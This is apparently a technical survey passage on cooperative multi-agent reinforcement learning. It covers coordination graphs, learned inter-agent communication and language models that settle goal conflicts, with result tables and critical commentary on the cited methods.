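| **Agent 2, target B** | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each total in the table is the highest value the team can reach if that agent takes that action. Agent 1 takes B and agent 2 takes A, for a team value of 6. Agent 1 gives up the target with the highest value for it because agent 2 would lose more by moving.

The messages don't help if the agents' situations are symmetric. If both agents value both targets at 3, every message is 3 and every total is 6. Each agent learns that the team can get 6 whichever target that agent picks, but it doesn't learn which target its teammate will pick. If both break the tie by taking the first target on the list, they collide and get 1.

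A very small difference is enough to break the tie. If agent 1's utility for A is 3.1, agent 1 has totals of 6.1 for A and 6 for B, while agent 2 has 6 for A and 6.1 for B, so agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to the value tables before the agents exchange messages. The noise is meant for exploration, but it would also break ties, because all agents use the same altered values.

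Max-plus is certain to settle on the right answer only if the graph has no cycles. In a line of agents, information travels from one end to the other and stops, but in a triangle, agent 1's information can pass through agents 2 and 3 and return to agent 1 as if it were new. The messages may then keep growing or never settle. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) reports that subtracting the average from each message before sending it often solves this in practice. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead damp the messages, so that they change more gradually from round to round.

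The agents also have to exchange these messages at every time step, both during and after training. A coordination graph therefore suits a team with a central computer or a reliable network. It does not fit the usual form of CTDE, in which each trained agent acts only on its own history.

### Deep coordination graphs

Kok and Vlassis combined coordination graphs with Q-learning in sparse cooperative Q-learning. They stored each pair's payoffs in a table indexed by the state and both agents' actions, which limited the method to small problems. In 2019, Castellini and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks, but only for one-step games, and they trained a separate network for every pair.

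Böhmer and colleagues' deep coordination graph (DCG) uses the same networks for all agents and all pairs. One network summarises each agent's history. DCG computes an agent's utilities from its summary, and a pair's payoffs from both agents' summaries. What agents 1 and 2 experience together therefore also improves the payoff estimates for agents 5 and 6. Training applies the usual Q-learning update to the total and uses max-plus to find the best next joint action.

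Large payoff tables remain a problem. In StarCraft battles against eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so a pair has 169 joint actions, and each training example updates only one of them. DCG can approximate the table by a sum of $K$ products:

$$f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(a_i)\, h_k(a_j)$$

With $K = 1$, the network produces 26 numbers instead of 169, but the approximation discards detail that matters for avoiding duplicates. One product can express a penalty for sharing either of two targets, while an exact penalty for sharing any of ten targets requires nine products.

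Böhmer and colleagues first tested DCG on a hunting task designed to cause relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an action that is safe when their partners act randomly. Eight agents chased eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. To catch a prey, two agents next to it had to attempt the catch at the same step. A successful catch earned the team 10 points and removed both agents and the prey from the grid. An agent that tried alone incurred a penalty $p$.

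With $p = -2$, an attempt has a positive average reward only if a teammate joins in more than one time in six. A teammate that picks at random among six available actions joins in one time in six if it is next to the prey, and never otherwise. Early in training, an attempt therefore has a negative average reward.

Without a penalty, VDN did as well as DCG, but it became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely once $p$ reached −1.5. At $p = -2$, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learners all ended with a return of 0, while DCG with every pair of agents connected learned a near-optimal policy in every run. QTRAN, which has a value function over all agents' actions at once, and a coordination graph without shared networks also learned the task but needed more experience.

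The full graph has 28 edges. Böhmer and colleagues also tried a ring, which has eight, and a line and a star, which have seven each. With each of these smaller graphs, some runs found near-optimal policies and others scored 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened between agents that shared no edge. The network would then have had no payoff for those pairs in which to record the success, and the agents would have stopped trying before connected pairs had succeeded.

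Max-plus is guaranteed to find the best joint action on a line or a star, but not on the full graph. The full graph was still more reliable. In this task, having a payoff for the right pair mattered more than maximising the total exactly.

In a second hunting task, one agent could catch a prey alone. At every step, a coin toss determined whether a catch earned or lost 1 point, and agents could see the result only near one randomly chosen corner. Teams without a graph had to find the corner and herd prey towards it. With DCG, one agent could stay near the corner while its neighbours hunted elsewhere, because the payoffs they shared with that agent depended on its observations. All the graph shapes beat the methods without a graph. The edges in DCG can therefore improve a team's results by sharing observations as well as by giving values to joint choices.

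### Why the advantage mostly disappears in StarCraft

DCG did about as well as VDN on almost all of the six StarCraft II battles tested. Böhmer and colleagues used the approximation with $K = 1$ because full payoff tables had performed poorly. A version of DCG that also used the global state during training matched QMIX.

Böhmer and colleagues conclude that these battles probably don't cause relative overgeneralisation. This is plausible, since a unit that fires without help still does damage, whereas a hunter that strikes alone is penalised. If an action is reasonably good whatever the teammates do, a sum of individual values can rank it correctly, and the pairwise payoffs add little. The StarCraft results therefore show that DCG can handle larger tasks without learning more slowly than VDN, but they provide little evidence of how well it resolves conflicts.

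### Replacing payoffs with attention

DCG's designer decides in advance which agents to connect. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) points out that almost all methods use a graph drawn by hand, a simple rule such as connecting nearby agents, or a graph learned entirely from experience, and it considers language models as another source. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) calls learning a sparse graph that can change a core issue in this area.

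Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the strength of each edge vary with the situation. Their method, DICG, encodes each agent's observation $o_i$ as a list of numbers $e_i$ and computes the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$:

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_j^{\top} W e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k^{\top} W e_i)}$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights that one agent gives to the whole team add up to 1. DICG then mixes each agent's numbers with its teammates' according to these weights and adds the result to the original numbers. It shares information among agents and lets the network learn how to use it, without payoffs for pairs of actions or max-plus. This is why Li and colleagues call the graph implicit.

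In one version of DICG, the agents use the mixed information while acting. In the other, only the critic uses it during training, and each trained agent acts on its own observations. Li and colleagues tested both in a traffic simulation where cars had to cross junctions without colliding and could see only one square around them. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

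| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, each car acts on its own observations | 90.2 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| DICG in the critic only | 95.6 | 90.8 | 82.2 |
| DICG while acting | 98.1 | 80.5 | 22.8 |

Sharing information while acting helped slightly in the easy version but did great harm in the hard one, which had more cars. Using the graph only in the critic helped in all three versions. When Li and colleagues gave all teammates equal weight in the hard version, the success rate fell from 82.2% to 72.0%, so most of the gain there came from learning which cars mattered.

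In a version of the hunting task, DICG was the only method that learned quickly and reliably as the penalty for lone attempts grew. The agents also gave more weight to distant teammates when the penalty was higher. This makes sense because an agent that must not hunt alone has to find a partner, who may be far away. A rule that connects only nearby agents would have left out the edges between distant teammates.

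The critic-only version can improve an agent's learning signal, but the trained agents still follow independent policies, so identical agents gain no new way to choose differently.

### Keeping only the edges that matter

A complete graph of 15 agents has 105 edges, and max-plus sends messages along each of them several times per step. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, keep an edge only if one agent's choice makes a large difference to the other. Their method, CASEC, scores each edge by how much the payoff varies with the teammate's action:

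$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\bigl[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\bigr]$$

In the example with two targets, the payoff $q_{ij}$ is −5 if the agents share a target and 0 otherwise. Once agent 1 has picked A, the payoff is −5 or 0 depending on agent 2, which gives a variance of 6.25. If the two agents were so far apart that they never competed for a target, the payoff and its variance would both be 0. Wang and colleagues prove a bound under which removing an edge is less likely to change the agents' choices when the variance of its payoff is small. CASEC recalculates the scores at every step and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges.

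They built six tasks to test the method and searched for the share of edges that worked best in each.

| Task | Agents | What the agents must do | Messages saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 15 | Scan the same moving target together | 90% |
| Aloha | 10 | Avoid transmitting at the same time as a neighbour | 80% |
| Pursuit | 10 | Catch prey in pairs | 70% |
| Disperse | 12 | Send enough agents to the hospital that needs them | 60% |
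| Hallway | 12 | Reach a goal at the same moment as the rest of the group | 50% |
| Gather | 5 | All go to the best of three places | 30% |

CASEC could drop the most edges where each agent affected only a few others. In Sensor, performance rose and then fell as the graph gained edges. CASEC did better than DCG's complete graph there, but DCG did better in Hallway. Gather, a longer version of the climbing game, needed most of its edges.

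Wang and colleagues examined why DCG did poorly in Sensor by removing edges from its trained graph. The results didn't change, so the agents were choosing by their utilities alone. They suspect that one shared network could not learn accurate payoffs for so many pairs. A complete graph can represent more than a sparser one, but that helps only if the network learns to use the extra edges.

CASEC's sparse graphs can reinforce early errors, because it picks edges using its payoff estimates and those edges then influence which payoffs it learns. In one StarCraft battle, learning broke down until Wang and colleagues added a network that represents each action by its predicted effects, so that training on one action improves the estimates for others. With this addition, CASEC clearly beat DCG. But a complete graph with the same addition reached similar performance after five million steps, so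 in these battles sparsity mainly made learning faster.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on the error of the learned values. For value tables trained on $m$ samples, it has the form

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\beta + \epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

The term $\beta$ is the error from splitting the team's value into pairs, and $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is the error max-plus makes in finding the best joint action. More edges can reduce $\beta$, but they also create cycles, which can increase $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$. On a graph without cycles, $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies both errors by 100. A designer can't use the bound to choose the number of edges, because the sizes of the two errors depend on the task. CASEC does not guarantee a small $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$, since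 the graphs it learns often still contain cycles.

### Groups, histories and arrows

More recent methods build the graph from more than the current observations. *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) sorts agents into groups by their recent observations. Its method, GACG, samples edge weights from a distribution in which the weights of edges inside the same group tend to rise and fall together. Agents share information along these edges, and QMIX combines their values.

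An additional training term is meant to make agents in the same group behave alike and agents in different groups behave differently. However, the printed formula divides the distance between groups by the distance within them, so minimising it would do the opposite. Similar behaviour is useful in a battle where neighbouring units should attack the same enemy. In navigation, though, agents with similar observations are the most likely to choose the same target, so making them behave more alike could cause more conflicts.

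Duan and colleagues tested GACG only in StarCraft, with five runs on each of six maps. It learned quickly and reached high win rates, but on two of the maps all the methods ended up about equal. DICG was the weakest method in the battle of eight marines against nine, although Li and colleagues had reported an 87% win rate for it in the same battle, compared with 60% for QMIX and 55% for DCG. Rankings of these methods evidently depend heavily on the training setup.

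In *Inferring Latent Temporal Sparse Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024) estimate from past observations how likely each pair of agents is to need a connection, then draw a sparse graph from these probabilities. To help the network build useful graphs, they also train it to predict the next observations and to infer the present situation from limited data. Jin and colleagues' central advisor also uses a graph that connects agents across space and time.

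A network can also learn the arrows of an action dependency graph, which show who decides after whom. *GCS* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to generate the arrows and another to choose the actions. It limits the graph's depth, the length of its longest chain of decisions. If three agents all wait only for a fourth, the team needs two rounds of decisions instead of the four it would need if the agents decided one at a time.

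### Do graphs prevent duplicate choices?

Most of these experiments reward agents for acting together. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the opposite demand in cooperative navigation, with equal numbers of agents and landmarks. Their own method, CG-CMARL, connects every pair and learns separate values for covering landmarks and for avoiding collisions. A weight $\lambda$ combines the two when the agents act:

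$$Q = Q_{\text{cover}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{collision}}$$

A user can make the same trained team more or less cautious by changing $\lambda$. The table shows the percentage of landmarks that had an agent nearby at the end of an episode, for teams that gave no weight to collisions.

| Agents | Independent Q-learning | QMIX | MAPPO | DCG | CG-CMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 | 47.6 |
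| 4 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 24.2 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 27.1 |

In teams of three, DCG covered about as many landmarks as independent learners, and in larger teams it covered more. But the biggest difference was CG-CMARL's lead over DCG. Both methods use pairwise payoffs and message passing, so the graph can't explain that lead. CG-CMARL also trains with difference rewards, which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe only for their own method, so better credit assignment may account for much of the lead.

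These figures are averages over only two runs, and even the best team of three left more than half the landmarks uncovered. The paper's main text gives a coverage of 70–82% for three agents, but its detailed results contradict this. Raising $\lambda$ reduced collisions but also greatly reduced coverage. With three agents and $\lambda = 5$, collisions fell by about two thirds, and coverage dropped to 3.9%.

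*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on Disperse, which it describes as sending $n$ agents to $n$ identical zones with exactly one agent in each. The SACHI method is similar to DICG, but its agents are also numbered, and two more attention layers let each agent decide what information to take from each teammate. The table gives average rewards over five runs for nine of the methods, and values closer to zero are better.

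| Method | Reward in Disperse |
|---|---|
| DICG | −0.36 |
| SACHI | −0.37 |
| DGN, which gives all teammates equal weight | −0.39 |
| DCG | −1.16 |
| CASEC | −2.00 |
| Independent Q-learning | −2.36 |
| MAPPO | −2.54 |
| QMIX | −2.57 |
| VDN | −2.59 |

The three methods that mix all agents' information did best, and learning which agents to attend to made almost no difference. DCG, which uses explicit payoffs, came next, and CASEC, which uses a sparse graph, lost much of DCG's advantage. This fits a task in which any two agents can collide, so removing any edge is risky.

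There are two reasons for caution. Gupta and colleagues write that SACHI needs no explicit communication between trained agents, but each agent's values depend on all its teammates' observations, so the agents must share those observations somehow. QMIX and VDN agents had no access to their teammates' observations. It is also unclear which version of the task Gupta and colleagues used. In Wang and colleagues' task of the same name, 12 agents choose among four hospitals and lose points only when too few go to the one in need. If Gupta and colleagues used that version, the rewards measure shortages, not duplicates.

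Some researchers argue that pairs are too small a unit. If a target falls only when three agents attack it at once, no sum of pairwise payoffs equals the reward for defeating it. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that a payoff table for all three agents would solve this, but with the 25 actions per agent in their navigation task, it would need 15,625 entries, compared with 625 for a pair. In their paper on AGP, Gupta and colleagues also argue that graphs of pairs cannot capture general coordination among larger groups without becoming impractical.

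Pairs can still go further than this argument suggests. Take the AGP paper's team of five drones, of which exactly two must climb. Give each drone a utility of 3 for climbing, and give each pair a payoff of −2 if both climb. The total for $m$ climbing drones is then

$$3m - 2 \cdot \frac{m(m-1)}{2} = 4m - m^2$$

This total is 3 when one drone climbs, 4 when two climb and 3 when three climb, so exactly two is best. The values don't equal the true rewards of 1 and 0, but they lead to the right number of climbers. They don't determine which two drones should climb, because all ten pairs have the same total. Max-plus would give every drone a tie between climbing and staying.

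## Communication and prediction: learning what teammates intend to do

In a coordination graph, the designer specifies that each message contains one number for each action a neighbour could take. Agents can also learn what to tell each other, or learn to predict their teammates' choices without messages. How well these approaches prevent conflicts depends mostly on what the agents communicate or predict.

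### Observations, intentions and commitments

A message can carry an observation, such as the position of a target the receiver can't see, or an intention, such as "heading for target A". It can also carry a commitment, which is an intention the sender will not change.

Sharing observations helps when agents conflict because one lacks information the other has. If agent 1 can't see that agent 2 is standing next to target A, a message about agent 2's position lets agent 1 leave A alone. But if both agents are equally far from A and B, exchanging observations doesn't help, because both ways of dividing the targets still look equally good. The agents also need a tie-breaking rule, such as "the agent with the lower number takes A".

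An announced intention can be out of date as soon as a teammate receives it. If two agents both announce A and each responds to the clash by switching to B, they collide again. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch between announcement and action "message deceiving". Its remedy is to let only one agent of a pair see the other's plan. The agent that announced the plan then has no reason to change it, so the intention becomes a commitment. The agents are in effect choosing in turn, and they have to learn who leads and who follows.

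A commitment may have to last several steps. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), for example, a manager repeats each goal it assigns so that its workers have time to make progress towards it.

### Learning what to send

The obvious way for agents to learn to communicate is to treat sending a message as another action, with its own Q-values. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) calls this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) and explains why it often fails. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, but the receiver can't learn to interpret messages that don't yet mean anything.

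They illustrate the problem with a small game. Each of two agents sees a random bit, agent 1 sends agent 2 one bit, and agent 2 then picks an action. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both observed bits and the action. Until agent 2 uses the message, each of its actions earns 0 on average. Both possible messages therefore have a Q-value of 0, and agent 1 has no reason to prefer either.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more direct feedback. During training, it connects the output of the sender's network to the input of the receiver's, so the message $m$ can be any real number. The receiver's error $L_2$ then produces a gradient for the sender's weights $\theta_1$:

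$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_1}$$

The gradient measures how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error in this case. It depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the cases with rewards of +1 and −1 no longer cancel out.

After training, the agents can send only bits. DIAL prepares them for this by adding noise to the messages during training and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1:

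$$\hat m = \begin{cases}\text{logistic}(m + \text{noise}) & \text{during training}\\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, so the agents learn to send values near the two extremes, and rounding these to bits loses little information. In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged four one-bit messages and then had to name each other's digit. Agents trained with DIAL developed a binary code and solved the task, while those trained with RIAL failed to learn it.

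### CommNet and the lever game

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, also train messages with gradients. In their model, CommNet, each agent $j$ has a list of numbers $h_j$ that summarises its situation. In each round $i$ of communication, it receives the average of its teammates' lists and updates its own:

$$c_j^{i} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} h_k^{i}, \qquad h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^{i}, c_j^{i})$$

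Here $J$ is the number of agents and $f^i$ is a network that all agents share. After the last round, each agent draws its action from probabilities based on its own list.

One of their tests resembles the permutation game. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers at the same time. Each agent sees only its own number, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Assigning each agent a fixed lever doesn't solve this game, because the team changes every round.

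CommNet agents trained with reinforcement learning pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without messages. Without messages, agents can do no better than about 67%, which they reach by spreading their choices evenly over the levers, so CommNet's higher score must come from communication. CommNet agents could still have picked the same lever in up to three rounds in ten, since one duplicate leaves 80% of the levers pulled.

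The agents did even better, at 99%, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained them on correct answers instead of rewards. The answers came from the researchers' own tie-breaking rule, which sorts the five agents by number and gives the first lever to the lowest, the second to the next, and so on. The internal states of these agents varied smoothly with their numbers, which suggests that they used messages to share the numbers they needed to apply the rule.

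In another test, agents learned a rule of this kind from rewards alone. Cars had to cross a junction without colliding, and each could see only the cells next to it. With the best of three network types, at least one collision occurred in 9.4% of episodes without messages and in 1.6% when the cars exchanged messages through CommNet. The cars used the messages to locate one another and a learned right of way to decide which should brake, with cars coming from the left never giving way to the others.

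### Whom to listen to

An average gives every agent much the same message, whatever it needs to know. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) lets agents weight their teammates' messages with attention. Each message has a content $v_i$ and a signature $k_i$, a short list of numbers that indicates which agents it may concern. The receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$ of the same length, and the better it matches a signature, the more weight that message gets:

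$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the signature. For example, an agent looking for a blue object can give more weight to messages from a teammate that is passing one.

Attention helped when agents needed different information. When four agents all looked for red objects on a large map, they succeeded 89.5% of the time with either TarMAC, which uses attention, or plain averaging of messages. When they looked for different colours, they succeeded 85.8% of the time with TarMAC, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% without messages.

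Exchanging messages twice before acting helped agents much more than making the messages longer. In a hard version of the traffic task, with four connected junctions, the success rate was 74.1% without messages, 78.9% with CommNet and 84.6% with TarMAC. It rose to 97.1% when TarMAC's agents had a second round of messages, perhaps because they could respond to what they heard in the first. Messages containing a single number worked almost as well as messages containing 64.

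### When to speak, and whom to ask

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, add a gate to CommNet. In their model, IC3Net, each agent chooses $g_k = 1$ to send or $g_k = 0$ to stay silent, and the average becomes

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C \sum_{k\neq j} g_k\, h_k$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix. The agents learn the gate by trial and error. When hunters competed for a reward, they stopped sending once they had reached the prey. When they shared the reward, they sent almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues suggest simply leaving the gate open in such tasks. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the gate as a black box and proposes basing the decision on how much the agents' beliefs differ.

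In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), an agent asks particular teammates for information. The method, I2C, first measures how much teammate $j$'s action matters to agent $i$. A central critic gives the probabilities with which agent $i$ should act, once with agent $j$'s action known and once without it. The influence of agent $j$ is the distance between the two:

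$$\mathcal{I}_i^j = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, o)\,\|\,P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, o)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ contains all agents' observations, $a_{-i}$ the actions of all agents except $i$, and $a_{-ij}$ those of all except $i$ and $j$. Suppose two agents are equally far from two targets, A and B. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 is taking A, it should almost certainly take B. If it doesn't know, A and B are equally good. The distance, which measures agent 2's influence on agent 1, is then about $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the agents never compete for a target, the influence is 0. A small network learns to predict from agent $i$'s own observation whether the influence exceeds a threshold. If so, agent $i$ sends agent $j$ a request, and agent $j$ replies with its observation.

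The reply doesn't contain agent $j$'s action. If both agents waited for each other's choice, neither could decide. Broadcasting actions in a fixed order avoids this problem. I2C instead adds a training term that helps agents infer a teammate's action from that teammate's observation. In the example with equal distances, however, an agent can't infer the choice from the observation, even if it correctly detects that the choice matters.

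Ding and colleagues tested I2C with seven agents and seven landmarks. Each agent saw only its three nearest landmarks and three nearest teammates. The first four methods in the table all use MADDPG, a learning algorithm that trains each agent's policy with a central critic.

| Method | Landmarks occupied, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| I2C | 6.13 |
| Ask visible teammates at random | 4.79 |
| Always ask all visible teammates | 4.69 |
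| No messages | 4.25 |
| TarMAC | 0.88 |
| IC3Net | 0.76 |

Agents that asked every teammate covered, on average, less than half a landmark more than agents without messages, while agents that asked selectively covered almost two more. Irrelevant messages evidently made learning harder. TarMAC and IC3Net agents mostly avoided collisions and did not approach the landmarks, but their low scores may be due more to how they were trained than to their messages.

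### Sharing plans over a limited channel

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) studies agents that communicate their intentions. Two agents on a grid must reach two different goals. Before sending a message, each agent uses a learned model of the world and its own policy to simulate its next few steps. An attention network then compresses the simulated path into a short message. Hill and colleagues report that this worked better than a freely learned one-bit message, especially on larger grids. The recipient learns where its teammate is likely to go, but both agents may still revise their plans at the same time.

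In *IntNet* (2026), self-driving cars first share what they see and information about their current policies, then their predicted intentions for the next few steps. Because bandwidth is limited, a scheduler decides which cars communicate in each round. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds messages with attention and adds a training term to make them more informative, on the assumption that attention alone is not enough in complex environments.

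When agents communicate to avoid duplicate choices, agreeing on whose message to follow can be harder than fitting the message into a narrow channel. One bit is enough to tell a teammate which of two targets to take, and 22 bits can identify any one of the 3.6 million ways to assign ten agents to ten different targets.

Lost messages are more dangerous. If agent 1 commits to a target but 10% of its messages don't arrive, and agent 2 guesses whenever one is missing, the agents will collide in 5% of attempts. A fixed fallback rule can prevent these collisions, provided both agents know that the message is missing.

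### Do agents use the messages?

A team with a communication channel may do well without using it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where it changes what the receiver does. Many studies measure only signalling. One common measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$, meaning how much the message reveals about the action:

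$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-step games whose rewards changed every round. The agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. In games with two actions, one agent clearly signalled its next action, and speaker consistency, which measures how closely messages track the sender's own actions, was 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the receiver saw it, speaker consistency was still 0.198. The original messages still predicted the sender's action, even though they could not have influenced the receiver.

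This happened because the network produced messages and actions from the same hidden layer. That layer had learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output was related to the action. With separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. When Lowe and colleagues changed the messages, the receiver's action probabilities stayed almost the same in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The agents in this study had partly conflicting interests, but a shared hidden layer could have the same effect in a cooperative team.

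Removing messages from a trained team is not a reliable test either. A network may fail because it has never received an empty message, even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel can help agents learn, whether or not they communicate. Lowe and colleagues recommend altering individual messages and measuring how the receiver's behaviour changes.

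One-bit messages made little difference to the agents' success in Hill and colleagues' experiments. On a six-by-six grid where the agents could see everything, they succeeded 89.4% of the time with messages and 88.6% when every message was set to 0. With limited vision, the rates were 31.9% and 30.3%. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively used the messages, but distinguishing the first difference from chance would take about 12,000 test episodes per condition, and the second about 6,000.

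They also found that one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving a 1. Both the message and the move depend on positions that both agents could see, so this difference doesn't prove that the agent was responding to the message.

### Predicting choices from movement

Agents that see each other can often predict each other's choices without messages. In cooperative navigation, an agent that has just moved towards target A has probably chosen A. *Information-Bottleneck-Based Behavior Representation Learning for Multi-agent Reinforcement learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to predict teammates' actions from such movements. For each teammate, an encoder compresses the positions of the targets and the teammate's last two positions into a short code, and a classifier learns to recover the teammate's action from that code. The agent's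 Q-network then receives the codes for all teammates, along with the agent's own observation and last action.

The method, IBORM, trains these parts together by minimising

$$L = J_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 J_{\text{DRL}} + \lambda_2\, I(\phi; z) - \lambda_3\, I(z; a)$$

The term $J_{\text{CE}}$ is the classifier's error in identifying the teammate's action, and $J_{\text{DRL}}$ is the usual Q-learning error. The mutual information $I(\phi;z)$ measures how much the code retains about the positions, so minimising it removes detail. The last term favours codes that retain information about the teammate's action. Together, the information terms form an "information bottleneck", which removes whatever doesn't help to predict the action. Training on the Q-learning error preserves other details that are useful for the task. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 10, 0.001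 and 0.1, and used additional networks to estimate the mutual information.

The table compares the success rates of IBORM and two simpler versions, in percent over 1,000 random test tasks. One simpler version learned the code only from the Q-learning error, and the other added the classifier but not the information terms.

| Agents and targets | Q-learning error only | With classifier | IBORM |
|---|---|---|---|
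| 3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| 5 | 96.1 | 92.9 | 97.1 |
| 6 | 91.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

The differences were small with up to six agents. With seven, the simplest version failed completely, while adding the classifier raised the success rate to 82.5%. The information terms added another five percentage points. In teams of six, they made learning faster but did not raise the final success rate. If $\lambda_2$ was too large, learning failed because the code lost too much information.

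Prediction from movement is delayed because there is no movement to observe at the start of an episode, so two agents can choose the same target before either has evidence of the other's choice. The classifier also identifies the action a teammate has just taken, which is a good guide to the next one only if the teammate keeps to its target. If two agents notice a conflict and both switch targets, their predictions are wrong. The success rates don't show how often such conflicts occurred, because agents have 30 steps to reach their targets and can recover from early ones.

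### Language models that nominate a winner

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested whether language models can settle such clashes. The models received written instructions and, in some cases, a picture of the map, but no training on the task. Two to six agents had to reach an equal number of goals on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles. Every agent knew the whole map and the distance from each agent to each goal. A language model ranked the goals separately for each agent, and the agents exchanged their rankings once. An ordinary path-finding algorithm then moved the agents.

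When several agents chose the same goal or cell, each queried its own copy of the model to select which agent should get it. If all copies selected the same agent, that agent got it, and the others took their next choice or waited. If the copies' selections differed, the agents waited one step and queried again with the candidates listed in reverse order. If the selections still differed, a random draw decided.

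For example, suppose agent 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while agent 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If agent 1 takes G, agent 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If agent 2 takes G, both agents arrive within 5 steps. Agent 2 should therefore take G, although agent 1 is closer to it. A rule that always favours the lowest-numbered agent would wrongly send agent 1 to G.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 maps. These runs produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between two agents. They then repeated each run with the same initial rankings but used the fixed rule to resolve conflicts. The makespans are average numbers of steps and exclude runs that did not finish within 100 steps.

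| Model | First-round agreement (%) | Random draws (%) | Makespan, fixed rule | Makespan, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6 | 0.3 | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9 | 0.9 | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9 | 0.9 | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2 | 0.6 | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7 | 9.3 | 18.16 | 17.07 |
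| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 16.3 | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment had an average makespan of 13.17. A greedy method without a language model, in which each agent went for the nearest goal and the lowest-numbered agent won conflicts, averaged 16.11. Letting the model decide improved the average for all seven models and reduced failed runs from 37 to 9, though some individual runs took longer than with the fixed rule.

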